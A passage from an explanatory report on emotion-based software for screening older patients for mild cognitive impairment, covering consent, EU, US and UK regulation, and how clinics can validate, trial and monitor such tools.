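| The tool records bystanders | A private room and a camera that films only one chair | Watch a sample recording |

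Once the video is deleted, nobody can find out why the software flagged a particular patient. A sensible compromise is to keep the video until the follow-up assessment is finished and then delete it. Using a recording to train a model needs a separate opt-in, because deleting the recording afterwards does not remove its effect on the model.

### The case against strict opt-in

The people who most need an assessment may be the least likely to ask for one. Simon and colleagues note that some patients hide their difficulties because they are embarrassed or afraid of losing their independence. *Predicting Working Memory in Healthy Older Adults* argues that automatic alerts from everyday conversation could shorten delays caused by fear of a diagnosis. Doctors already notice a patient's flat expression or long pauses without asking permission, and some health systems search medical records for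 signs of dementia.

Many patients could refuse screening. When Colonel's team phoned 2,894 patients about its study, 1,737 (60%) declined. Suppose a practice wants to screen 1,000 patients, 200 of them impaired, with software as accurate as Colonel's was in Chicago. If it screened everyone without asking, it would flag 136 of the 200. If it asked and 60% refused, with impaired patients refusing as often as the others, it would flag only about 55.

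The real loss would probably be smaller, because Colonel's team was phoning strangers during the Covid-19 pandemic and asking them to join a study with a half-hour interview. More patients might agree to a short test if their own doctor asked them. Secret screening would also only postpone many of the refusals. In the IU-CHOICE trial, 66% of people who screened positive declined an assessment, and at that rate only 46 of the 136 would get one. The software would also wrongly flag about 291 unimpaired people who had never agreed to a test. Some of Wurtz's patients said they would oppose screening if their doctor was not open about it, so secret screening could lose the trust of the people it is meant to reach.

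No trial has shown that early detection clearly improves people's lives, which weakens the argument for screening without explicit consent. For now, staff can reach most of the same people by asking every eligible patient for consent at the start of a visit, instead of waiting for volunteers. They should offer a paper test to anyone who refuses the recording, since some people who dislike cameras are willing to answer questions. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* tracked who refused and why, and the practice should do the same so that it can see which patients it is missing.

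## Legal requirements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom

In all three jurisdictions, the rules for a tool depend mainly on its intended purpose, which regulators judge from the vendor's label, instructions and advertising. Two companies could therefore sell identical software under different rules if one calls it a test for memory problems and the other calls it a mood diary. A patient's consent does not settle whether a clinic may legally use a tool.

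### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Software that reports "sad" to a nurse fits this definition. It is debatable whether software that infers sadness internally but reports only "impaired" or "not impaired" does too.

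Software that screens for cognitive impairment is arguably not emotion recognition, because its purpose is to find a health problem. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support this argument. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and they state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

The same guidelines also support the opposite argument. Detecting a frown becomes emotion recognition when the software uses the frown to infer an emotion, as a two-stage tool does. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, and it counts a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood as emotion recognition even if nobody else sees the result. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it similarly unclear whether the Act's workplace ban covers software that infers emotion only as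 a secondary function.

A vendor should assume that a two-stage tool counts as emotion recognition, because it produces emotion scores even if no one looks at them. A tool that feeds facial movements directly into an impairment classifier probably does not.

A vendor would rarely benefit in a clinic if its tool fell outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, because the Act separately covers software that uses biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including health. The Commission gives the example of a system that detects early disease from the way patients walk and assigns them to stages. A tool that detects MCI from patients' faces does much the same.

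| What the software does | Emotion recognition | Sorting people by health |
|---|---|---|
| Shows staff emotion scores | Yes | Only if it also infers health |
| Infers emotion, reports only cognitive status | Disputed | Probably |
| Uses facial movements without emotion labels | Probably not | Probably |
| Analyses only typed text | No | No |

The Commission's draft lists EEG, heart signals, voice and eye tracking as biometric data. A headband that infers emotion from brain activity would therefore fall under the same rules as a camera that infers emotion.

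Lawyers disagree about what counts as biometric data under the AI Act. In EU data protection law, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this requirement, and the Commission concludes that the Act also covers data that does not identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. On that narrower reading, software that measures a smile but cannot identify the person might fall outside the emotion rules altogether.

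### High-risk duties and their dates

The EU AI Act lists both emotion recognition and sorting people by health as "high-risk" uses, which are legal but carry extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a second way to qualify as high-risk, which covers regulated products that need an independent assessment before sale. Many medical devices need this assessment, so a tool for detecting mild cognitive impairment (MCI) may be high-risk on both grounds.

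The vendor of a high-risk tool must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The clinic must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff to supervise the tool, and keep its logs.

A vendor can avoid these duties for a listed use by showing that its software does only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human decision. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, and a tool that estimates each person's cognitive health from a recording almost certainly profiles them. A vendor using the exemption must document its reasoning and register the tool in a public EU database, which the Commission encourages buyers to check. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exemption could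 be narrower than many vendors expect.

These guidelines are not binding and are still in draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) expects a final version by the end of the year.

Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards that vendors need were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

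| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that emotion recognition or biometric sorting is in use |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

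Under the plain wording of the text, the 2027 date should apply to a tool that is high-risk by both routes, rather than the 2028 date. A vendor who mentions only 2028 should explain why.

According to the law firm Cooley, a vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that has never met those duties. Buyers should ask when the model first went on sale and whether the vendor counts retraining the software as a significant change.

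Since August 2026, a clinic that uses emotion recognition or sorts patients by biometric data has had to tell them, and the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The only exemption is for detecting and investigating crime. Because the duty covers both uses, a clinic does not need to decide which one its tool falls under. Clinics still need patients' consent where data protection law requires it.

### The EU ban at work and in education

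The EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm CMS lists webcams and voice recognition among the technologies that the ban can cover.

The Commission's guidelines on the ban define a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people work, and they apply the ban to recruitment too. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, therapeutic uses qualify only if the tool is a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Monitoring stress or burnout does not qualify. The employer must show an explicit need, limit the use in time and scale, and never reuse the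 data for another purpose.

A care home is a workplace, so it may break the ban if a camera meant for residents also scores the emotions of staff. In the similar case of a business that reads its customers' emotions, the Commission says the business must not track employees and must have sufficient safeguards. Filming residents one at a time in a private room could meet that standard.

### Device class and health data in the EU

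Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease, but not if it is intended for general wellbeing. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

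An MCI screening tool would probably be in class IIa, since its errors mostly lead to an unnecessary test or a late assessment. A vendor who also promoted the tool for deciding who should receive lecanemab would find it hard to justify that class, because the drug can cause bleeding and swelling in the brain.

An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it gets a CE mark, while most manufacturers of class I devices certify their own. Transitional rules may allow some older software to stay in class I until the end of 2028, but if a new tool for mild cognitive impairment is in class I, a buyer should ask who classified it and why.

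These rules may soon change. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would relax the classification of certain devices. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association has a commercial interest as well as a safety argument, because its members test and certify products. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties no longer apply directly, but it left medical devices where they were. Even if medical devices were taken out, the Act's separate listing for emotion recognition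 might still cover some MCI tools.

Data protection law applies whatever the device's class. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process health data unless a specific exception applies. A score that suggests MCI is health data even if it is wrong. A clinic can usually rely on the exception for health care provided under professional secrecy, while a company selling an app to the public would normally need each user's explicit consent. Either should assess the risks in writing before it starts, because the GDPR requires this for large-scale processing of health data. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a clinician should decide what follows from a positive result.

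Regulators were using data protection law against emotion analysis before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded customer calls. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and still found that the bank had broken the GDPR. Arguing that its recordings are not biometric therefore does little to protect a vendor under the GDPR.

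### Devices, wellness products and decision support in the United States

No US federal law specifically covers emotion recognition in health care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A tool that tells people they may have MCI meets that definition whether it analyses faces, voices or answers to questions. Vendors who want to avoid FDA review usually rely on one of two exclusions, and the agency revised its guidance on both in January 2026.

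The first is for general wellness products, which must be low-risk and make no claim about diagnosing or treating a disease. Permitted subjects include mental acuity and stress management. An app marketed with "see how expressive you were this week" could qualify, but one marketed with "spot early memory loss" could not. The revised guidance also lets a wellness product suggest that a user see a professional, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This leaves a grey area in which an app could send worried users to their doctors with a falling "expressivity score" without mentioning dementia.

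The second exclusion is for clinical decision support, and software must meet four conditions to use it.

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a device that acquires signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

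An emotion-based tool would almost certainly fail the first condition. EEG and heart recordings are signals, and the FDA treats an image as medical when software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if an ordinary camera took it. The tool would also have difficulty meeting the fourth condition, because a doctor cannot check how a neural network derived a score from a thousand frames of a face. A questionnaire that adds up a patient's answers by a published formula is much more likely to meet these conditions.

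### Cognitive tests that the FDA has reviewed

The FDA has a category for computerised cognitive assessment aids. These prescription devices interpret a person's score on a set of cognitive tasks but do not identify whether the person has a particular disease. The first was Cognivue, which the agency authorised in 2015 for people aged 55 to 95. Users turn a wheel to respond to moving and changing shapes on a screen. Its main study compared about 400 people's results with their scores on a short paper test, the Saint Louis University Mental Status exam, rather than with a specialist's diagnosis.

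CognICA times how quickly people recognise animals in pictures, and its maker announced US clearance in 2021. CognICA and Cognivue both score performance on a task and do not infer emotion. The FDA has exempted many devices in this category from review before sale if they do not claim to diagnose a specific disease, so "FDA-registered" or "FDA-listed" on a brochure may mean that nobody at the agency examined the evidence.

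An emotion-based tool would not fit the category easily, because watching a film is not a scored cognitive task. Its vendor would probably need the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for devices it authorises this way. A buyer can ask for the De Novo number, or the 510(k) number if the device was cleared as similar to an existing one, then look up the summary and compare the stated purpose with the vendor's claims.

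Canvas Dx, an autism diagnosis aid that the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2021, is an example of a tool with such evidence. The software combines two questionnaires with trained analysts' observations of home videos of a child. The company tested it on 425 children at 14 sites and compared its output with specialists' diagnoses. It gave a definite answer for only 32% of the children, and 81% of its positive results were correct. The FDA authorised it even though it often gave no definite answer, and required it to be used alongside a clinician's judgement. None of the emotion-based tools for MCI discussed here has been tested in a study of that kind.

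### US state laws on biometric and neural data

Illinois has the strictest and most litigated biometric law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company that collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry to explain in writing why it is collecting them and how long it will keep them, and to get a written release. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award, however many times the company scanned them.

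The law excludes information that a company captures from a patient in a health care setting, which protects most memory clinics but not wellness apps that people download at home. Its list of identifiers also omits EEG and heart signals, which the European Commission's draft includes.

Courts disagree about whether the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers face scans that cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it does not. In *Deyerler v. HireVue* (2024), a federal judge in Illinois let claims proceed over software that had analysed job applicants' faces during video interviews, and did not require the scans to be capable of identifying them. Emotion software usually measures a face without identifying the person, so its vendors' legal risk in Illinois depends heavily on which view prevails.

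Other states cover some of what Illinois leaves out. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company infers from other data, and lets consumers sue. Texas restricts the commercial capture of face geometry and voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to their general privacy laws, which could cover data from a consumer EEG headband. These state laws mostly do not apply to the patient records of clinics covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

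### Device rules and the data regulator in the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act does not apply in the UK, although a British company must follow it if it sells its software in the EU or if people there use the software's output. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law and have no equivalent of Rule 11. The same MCI tool might therefore be in class IIa in France and class I in England, where its maker could certify it without independent review. The government has said since 2022 that it intends to raise the class of much medical software, so buyers should check which rules are in force when they buy.

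Great Britain also accepts devices with a valid EU CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. A British clinic can insist on a class IIa CE mark, which requires a more demanding check than the domestic minimum. Devices of every class must be registered with the MHRA.

In October 2022 Stephen Bonner, deputy commissioner of the UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said of emotion analysis technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the ICO had yet to see any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements. This was a warning, not a ban, and it was not specifically about medical devices. But a clinic using an emotion-based tool should expect the ICO to ask for evidence that it works, because collecting sensitive data for a test that doesn't work is hard to justify as necessary.

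UK data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. A recording of a face is specially protected biometric data only if the organisation uses it to identify someone, but an inference about cognition is health data, which is specially protected whether or not it is used for identification. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions but kept tighter limits on decisions that rely on health data.

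### One app in three settings

Suppose a company makes an app that records people on video for ten minutes while they watch short films, infers their emotions, and compares the pattern with that of people who have MCI.

In the first setting, a memory clinic uses the app to help decide whom to assess further. In the second, the company removes every reference to memory, renames the output a "vitality score" and sells the app to the public. In the third, a bus company gives the app to drivers over 60.

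| Setting | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory clinic | Medical device, probably class IIa; patients must be told; high-risk duties from 2027 or 2028 | Needs FDA authorisation; HIPAA covers the records | Medical device; MHRA registration; health data rules |
| Wellness product | Possibly not a medical device, but still emotion recognition and so high-risk from December 2027 | May avoid FDA review; Illinois and Washington laws apply | Possibly not a medical device; ICO's warning applies |
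| Employer | Banned unless the medical or safety exception applies | Disability law limits medical tests of employees | No specific ban; data protection and equality law apply |

Labelling the app a wellness product helps the company most in the United States, where it can take the app out of the main regulator's oversight, although the company then loses the protection that Illinois gives to health care. In the EU, the label may exempt the app from the device rules but not from the AI Act, since the Commission lists a smartwatch mood monitor as high-risk. The label doesn't help anywhere if the advertising contradicts it. For example, an advertisement showing an anxious daughter and a forgetful father would be good evidence that the company intends the app to detect dementia.

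The bus company could not use the vitality version in the EU, because monitoring well-being does not qualify for the exception. It might use the clinical version if the app had a CE mark for detecting MCI, but it would have to show that testing every driver over 60 was strictly necessary for safety. That would be difficult, because only 19% of positive results at ages 60 to 64 would be correct. The drivers' consent would not help much, since European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

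In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act allows an employer to require a medical examination of current staff only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Testing all older drivers without any sign of a problem would be hard to defend, and might also be age discrimination. The company could offer the app in a voluntary health programme, but in Illinois it would still need a written release from each driver, because the exclusion for patients would probably not apply. A British employer would have to justify the test under data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits age and disability discrimination.

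The dispute over two-stage tools matters most to this employer. If the company rebuilt the app to calculate a cognitive score directly from facial movements, it could argue that the app no longer inferred emotions and that the EU ban did not apply. The app would still be a high-risk system that sorts drivers by health, and the employer would still need a lawful reason to process their health data.

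## Testing and monitoring a tool in a clinic

A tool can meet every legal requirement and still fail in the clinic that buys it. According to the review *Transforming sepsis management*, fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices have been tested in prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reanalysing old recordings. A buyer will usually have to ask for more evidence than the regulator did and gather some of it on site.

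### The intended use

Before looking at any evidence, the clinic should write down whom it will test, who will run the test and what staff will do after each result. Guidance for other dementia tests can serve as a model. UK guidance from the Association of British Neurologists and the Royal College of Psychiatrists covers who should have an Alzheimer's blood test, how to read the result and how to discuss it with patients, as reported in Dementia Researcher's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Guidance* (2026). *Clinical implementation of digital cognitive assessments* (2026), from a working group of the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, limits its recommendations to computerised tests that staff supervise in US clinics.

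Suppose a group of family practices wants to use an emotion-based tool at its yearly check for patients aged 80 to 84. A nurse will run the test on one model of tablet, in the same room each time. Patients with Parkinson's disease, a past stroke or an antipsychotic prescription will skip the recording and take a MoCA.

| Result | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Flagged | The nurse gives a MoCA and a depression questionnaire within four weeks, and a doctor explains the results |
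| Cleared | The nurse says that the result does not rule out MCI, and that the patient should come back with any concern |
| Unable to assess | The nurse offers a MoCA |

Writing this down can end a project early, for example if every patient the practices have in mind would need a MoCA regardless of the software's result.

### Validation stages

Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, divide the evidence for digital health measures into three stages. Verification shows that the sensor records accurately. Analytical validation shows that the algorithm turns the recording into a correct measurement of the body or behaviour. Clinical validation shows that the measurement identifies or predicts a clinical state in a defined group of patients. They wrote the framework mainly for drug trials but intended it for other users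 too. A 2024 extension, V3+, added usability validation, which checks that the intended users can operate the tool. *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* describes V3+ as the international standard for sensor-based tools.

Published research on dementia tools mostly reports clinical validation, the last stage of testing. Lott, Streel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias*, collected 172 pieces of evidence on 106 tools. Of these, 69% reported clinical validation, 34% analytical validation and 19% usability, and only three manuscripts reported verification. Manufacturers may have verified their sensors without publishing the results, so a buyer should ask for the documents. Lott's team also accepted each study's description of itself without checking it, so the 69% includes weak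 studies.

"Clinically validated" has more than one meaning. In Goldsack's framework, it refers to the link between a measurement and a condition, while benefit to patients is treated separately as clinical utility. *Quality of Evidence in Remote Monitoring of Patients With Liver Cirrhosis* uses the term for proof that a tool brings meaningful clinical benefits. A vendor could truthfully use the phrase after showing only that average scores differed between two groups.

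### The sensor in the room

Engineers verify a motion sensor by shaking it on a bench at a known acceleration and comparing its readings with that acceleration. They set the pass mark before testing, repeat the test over time, and compare several sensors with one another.

A clinic can test a face tool by pointing the tablet at a printed portrait with a neutral expression for a minute. Any smile or frown that the software records is an error. Staff can then film a colleague with the blinds open and shut, with and without glasses, and count the share of frames in which the software finds the face. The pass mark might be a usable face in 95% of frames. For a voice tool, they can play a recording through a loudspeaker and compare the measured pauses with the real ones. Alsuhaibani's team had to discard nearly half the recordings from the I-CONECT video calls, so a clinic should check how many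 of its own recordings are usable before it buys a tool.

These checks need frame-by-frame output, which Goldsack and colleagues say manufacturers often withhold. The contract should guarantee access to it.

Analytical validation is harder. Researchers can compare a facial movement score with the judgement of trained coders, much as they check a breathing sensor against a nurse who counts breaths. For emotion, they have only the patient's own report and the opinion of onlookers, which are less firm reference standards. Goldsack and colleagues conclude that the need for evidence of clinical validity and utility increases where no reference standard exists. A vendor who cannot show that patients labelled "sad" are sad should therefore give the clinic stronger evidence that the tool is clinically valid and useful.

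### Repeatability

A patient's MCI does not come and go within a week or two, so the score should stay about the same over that time. To test this, the developer records the same people twice, a week or two apart, at the same time of day. The second session needs different films of similar emotional strength, because people react less to a film they have already seen.

Suppose a tool scores people from 0 to 100 and flags anyone at 50 or above, and one person's scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 points.

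1. A woman whose long-run average is 54 is half a standard deviation above the cut-off. On about 31% of days the tool will clear her.
2. If she takes the test twice and the clinic averages the scores, the standard deviation falls to 8/√2, or 5.7, and the tool will still clear her 24% of the time.
3. Two scores from a person who has not changed will differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × 8, or 22 points, 95% of the time. A rise of 15 points since last year is therefore no evidence of decline.

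Vendors may instead quote an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If people's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, and each person's scores vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 8, the correlation is 144/(144 + 64), or 0.69. The clinic needs to know how often patients near the cut-off change sides, which even a respectable-sounding correlation doesn't show.

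Developers often already have the data to measure how much a person's result varies from day to day. For example, MECO, the Chinese film dataset, includes recordings of each participant on three days. Recording patients who take levodopa for Parkinson's disease before and after a dose on the same day would show how much their score depends on the drug.

### Separating MCI from other causes

To avoid spectrum bias, the next study should take consecutive patients, which means everyone who meets the criteria, in order of arrival.

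QUADAS-3, released in February 2026, is a tool for judging the risk of bias in diagnostic studies. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first describe the ideal test accuracy trial for their question, then compare each real study with it. They judge each accuracy estimate separately, which suits papers like the Turin study because its estimate for MCI was far more informative than its estimate for dementia.

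For the practices in the example, the ideal trial would enrol consecutive patients aged 80 to 84 at yearly checks in several towns. Specialists who had not seen the software's output would diagnose everyone within a few weeks. The researchers would keep patients with depression, Parkinson's disease or poor hearing in the study and count the false alarms in each group. Few vendors will have run such a trial, but practices can ask them about each way their own trials differed from it.

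### How many people to test

The margin of error on a sensitivity is 1.96 standard errors. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points either way, the number of people with MCI, n, has to be:

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 ≈ 246

The number to test depends on how common MCI is.

| People tested | Share with MCI | Number to test |
|---|---|---|
| Early seventies | 10% | 2,460 |
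| Aged 80 to 84 | 25.2% | 977 |
| Memory clinic | 50% | 492 |

Researchers like memory clinics partly because cognitive impairment is more common there. *Norms for Automatic Estimation of White Matter Hyperintensities Burden* puts it at 35% to 70% of patients, compared with 10% to 19% of the general population.

About half of all samples of 2,460 people would, by chance, contain fewer than 246 people with MCI. For a 90% chance of reaching 246, the researchers need about 2,660 people. If one in five gives no usable recording or never finishes the assessment, they need to enrol about 3,325.

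Everyone in the study needs the reference standard, including people the software clears. If doctors assess only the flagged patients, they will find none of the missed cases, and the sensitivity will look like 100%. Researchers can reduce the number of assessments by assessing everyone flagged and a random quarter of those cleared, then multiplying the missed cases in that quarter by four. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, this reduces the assessments from 2,460 to about 1,095, but widens the margin of error on sensitivity from 5 percentage points to about 9.

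A study needs enough people in each subgroup to estimate the tool's sensitivity for that subgroup. If 5% of the 246 people with MCI also have Parkinson's disease, the estimate for that subgroup comes from only 12 people and has a margin of error of 23 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require 62 people with both conditions, so researchers have to recruit them deliberately.

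### Whether the tool improves decisions

An accurate tool may still have no effect on patients. *AI as an intervention* argues for judging clinical AI as doctors judge a treatment, by its effect on patients, and for choosing the outcome to measure before development starts. To do this, researchers would randomly assign some of the practices to use the tool and others to continue as before. After a year, they would compare the number of MCI diagnoses that specialists confirmed, the number of unimpaired people sent for assessment, and patients' quality of life.

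If the tool leads nurses to give 35 MoCAs for every 100 patients, the comparison practices should also give 35 per 100, choosing patients by age and a short questionnaire. Otherwise the trial's estimate of the tool's benefit will include the benefit of giving more MoCAs.

### Reporting standards

The current standard for reports of AI diagnostic accuracy is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, developed with more than 240 people from different fields. It has 40 numbered items, and 18 items are new or modified compared with the 2015 version for tests in general. Several match the demands above. Researchers must state:

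- the intended use, the expected user and the expertise that the user needs
- whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series
- the recording device, its model and the software version
- whether they fixed the cut-off in advance or explored several
- how they handled missing and indeterminate results
- the planned sample size and how they chose it
- which other diagnoses the people without the condition had

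A weak study can still complete every item on a reporting checklist, even if it tests only 20 patients against 20 volunteers. Gaps in a checklist are still informative. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which a research team filled in for a study of sound recordings, nine entries have no page reference. They include the planned sample size, the analysis of errors and fairness, the study protocol and commercial interests. Some may not have applied to that study, but a buyer can ask about all nine.

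*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains that DECIDE-AI is for early studies of a tool in use, while SPIRIT-AI covers clinical trial protocols and CONSORT-AI covers trial reports. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items and CONSORT-AI adds 14, including the algorithm version, how people interact with the software, and an analysis of its errors. A vendor with only a STARD-AI paper has evidence about the tool's accuracy, but none yet about what happens when a nurse sees the score.

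### The silent trial

Before anyone acts on the tool's output, the clinic should run it silently, so that it scores real patients but the staff who treat them cannot see the scores. An NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, did this with software that reads chest X-rays. Because radiologists could not see the output, the software could not delay care or influence their judgement. The team used the results to adjust the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

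For the practices, the trial could run like this:

1. The vendor locks the software version and the cut-off, and the practices write both down.
2. Nurses record consecutive eligible patients who have agreed to take part and know that they will not get a score.
3. The software sends its output to a file that only the trial's analyst can open.
4. Every patient has the full assessment, from clinicians who do not know the output.
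5. The analyst compares the two and reports against targets that the practices set before the first recording.

In a silent trial, the software may flag a patient whom the doctor believes to be well, and nobody will act on the flag. Step 4 also deals with this ethical problem, because if everyone has the full assessment anyway, the patient loses nothing when the flag is ignored.

At 100 patients a month, the practices would need about ten months to reach 246 people with MCI. A shorter trial with 20 people with MCI, which would take about 80 patients, can still detect a serious failure. A sensible rule is to abandon the tool if it identifies 12 or fewer of the 20. A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail this test only 3% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 50% would fail 87% of the time.

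There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that methods and reporting varied widely, so a vendor's "successful silent deployment" needs the same scrutiny as any other study. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial can show how accurate the software is on incoming cases, how reliable it is and how it fails, but it cannot directly show that the software saves staff time.

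#### The cut-off and "unable to assess"

If the clinic doesn't want to use the vendor's cut-off, it can choose another from the silent trial's results. It then has to check the new cut-off on later patients, because a cut-off tends to look more accurate on the patients used to choose it.

The software also needs a third result besides "flagged" and "cleared", for patients whose faces it cannot track or whose condition the developers never studied. Suppose 100 people with MCI take the test, and the software cannot assess 20 of them and flags 64 of the other 80. The vendor will probably report a sensitivity of 80%, although the tool found only 64% of the people with MCI. If the nurse offers a MoCA to the 20 without a result as well as the 64 who were flagged, 84 of the 100 will be offered one. If the software fails as often with unimpaired patients, a fifth of them will also be offered a MoCA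 because they have no result, and the practices have to budget for that.

Staff should not repeat a failed recording until a result appears. One retry, with glasses cleaned and the blinds closed, is reasonable.

#### Results by subgroup

The report on the trial should give the number of patients flagged, cleared and not assessed, among those with and without MCI, broken down separately by age band, sex, ethnicity, Parkinson's disease and depression. Counts matter more than percentages here, because "100% sensitivity in Black patients" may mean two people out of two. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about heart drugs, recommends that a silent evaluation also record how often patients fall outside the group the model supports. Here, that would show how many patients the exclusions remove. If a third of people aged 80 to 84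 have to skip the recording, the tool may not be worth buying.

#### The power to override

Once the scores are visible, clinicians must be able to overrule them in either direction without asking permission. For example, a doctor can order a MoCA for a patient the tool cleared who keeps losing her way home, or postpone follow-up for a flagged patient whose wife died last week and record the reason.

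The software should hide the score until the doctor has recorded whether she suspects impairment, because overriding the score means little if she has no opinion of her own.

### AI for brain scans as a comparison

Software that reads brain scans is years ahead of emotion recognition in dementia care, but memory clinics still hardly use it. Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026) reports on Neuro-AIM, an expert consensus published in October 2026. The team found 18 existing guidelines and 12 policy or legal frameworks on AI in health care. Five applied to brain imaging, and none addressed the specific needs of memory clinics.

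In *From research to clinical practice* (Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues, 2025), a panel of six clinicians, six academics and four people from industry answered three rounds of anonymous questionnaires and saw the group's views between rounds. They agreed on eight statements, which the paper groups under four themes: purpose, quality, interactions with clinicians and memory clinics, and privacy and ethics. Purpose corresponds to the written intended use and quality to the validation stages, so the practices could use the same headings.

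Six of the eight statements reached strong consensus, defined as more than 70% of the votes, and the other two drew between 50% and 69%. Fourteen members completed all three rounds, so ten votes would have been enough for strong consensus. The statements are expert opinion about what good tools should be like, not evidence that tools meeting them help patients.

Emotion-based tools would also require a new procedure, recording patients on video while they watch films, whereas clinics already use MRI routinely in diagnosing dementia. A radiologist can check the software's result against the scan, but a doctor who replays a video of a blank face can't tell from it whether the patient is impaired.

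A second panel took up this point for software that looks for brain swelling and bleeding, side effects of lecanemab and donanemab. The software raised sensitivity by about 16 points for swelling and 10 for bleeding, while specificity fell by 3% to 9%, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI 輔助阿茲海默症 MRI 異常偵測 提升患者治療安全性* (何, 2026). The panel judged this a good trade-off, provided that a radiologist checks every result against the full scan and that hospitals validate the software locally and keep auditing it. This reasoning does not apply to screening for MCI, because missing MCI at a routine check is seldom dangerous within days, as missing a bleed in someone on these drugs can be, and false alarms can outnumber the cases.

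### Failures after launch

A tool that worked in a trial can fail later, so the clinic should agree before launch on what would make it stop using the tool. The numbers in the table are examples for a clinic that tests 100 patients a month.

| Failure | Sign | Monthly measure | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff defer to the score | Notes give the score as the only reason for a decision | Cases in which the doctor changed her mind after seeing the score, checked against the later assessment | More changes for the worse than for the better over three months: hide the scores |
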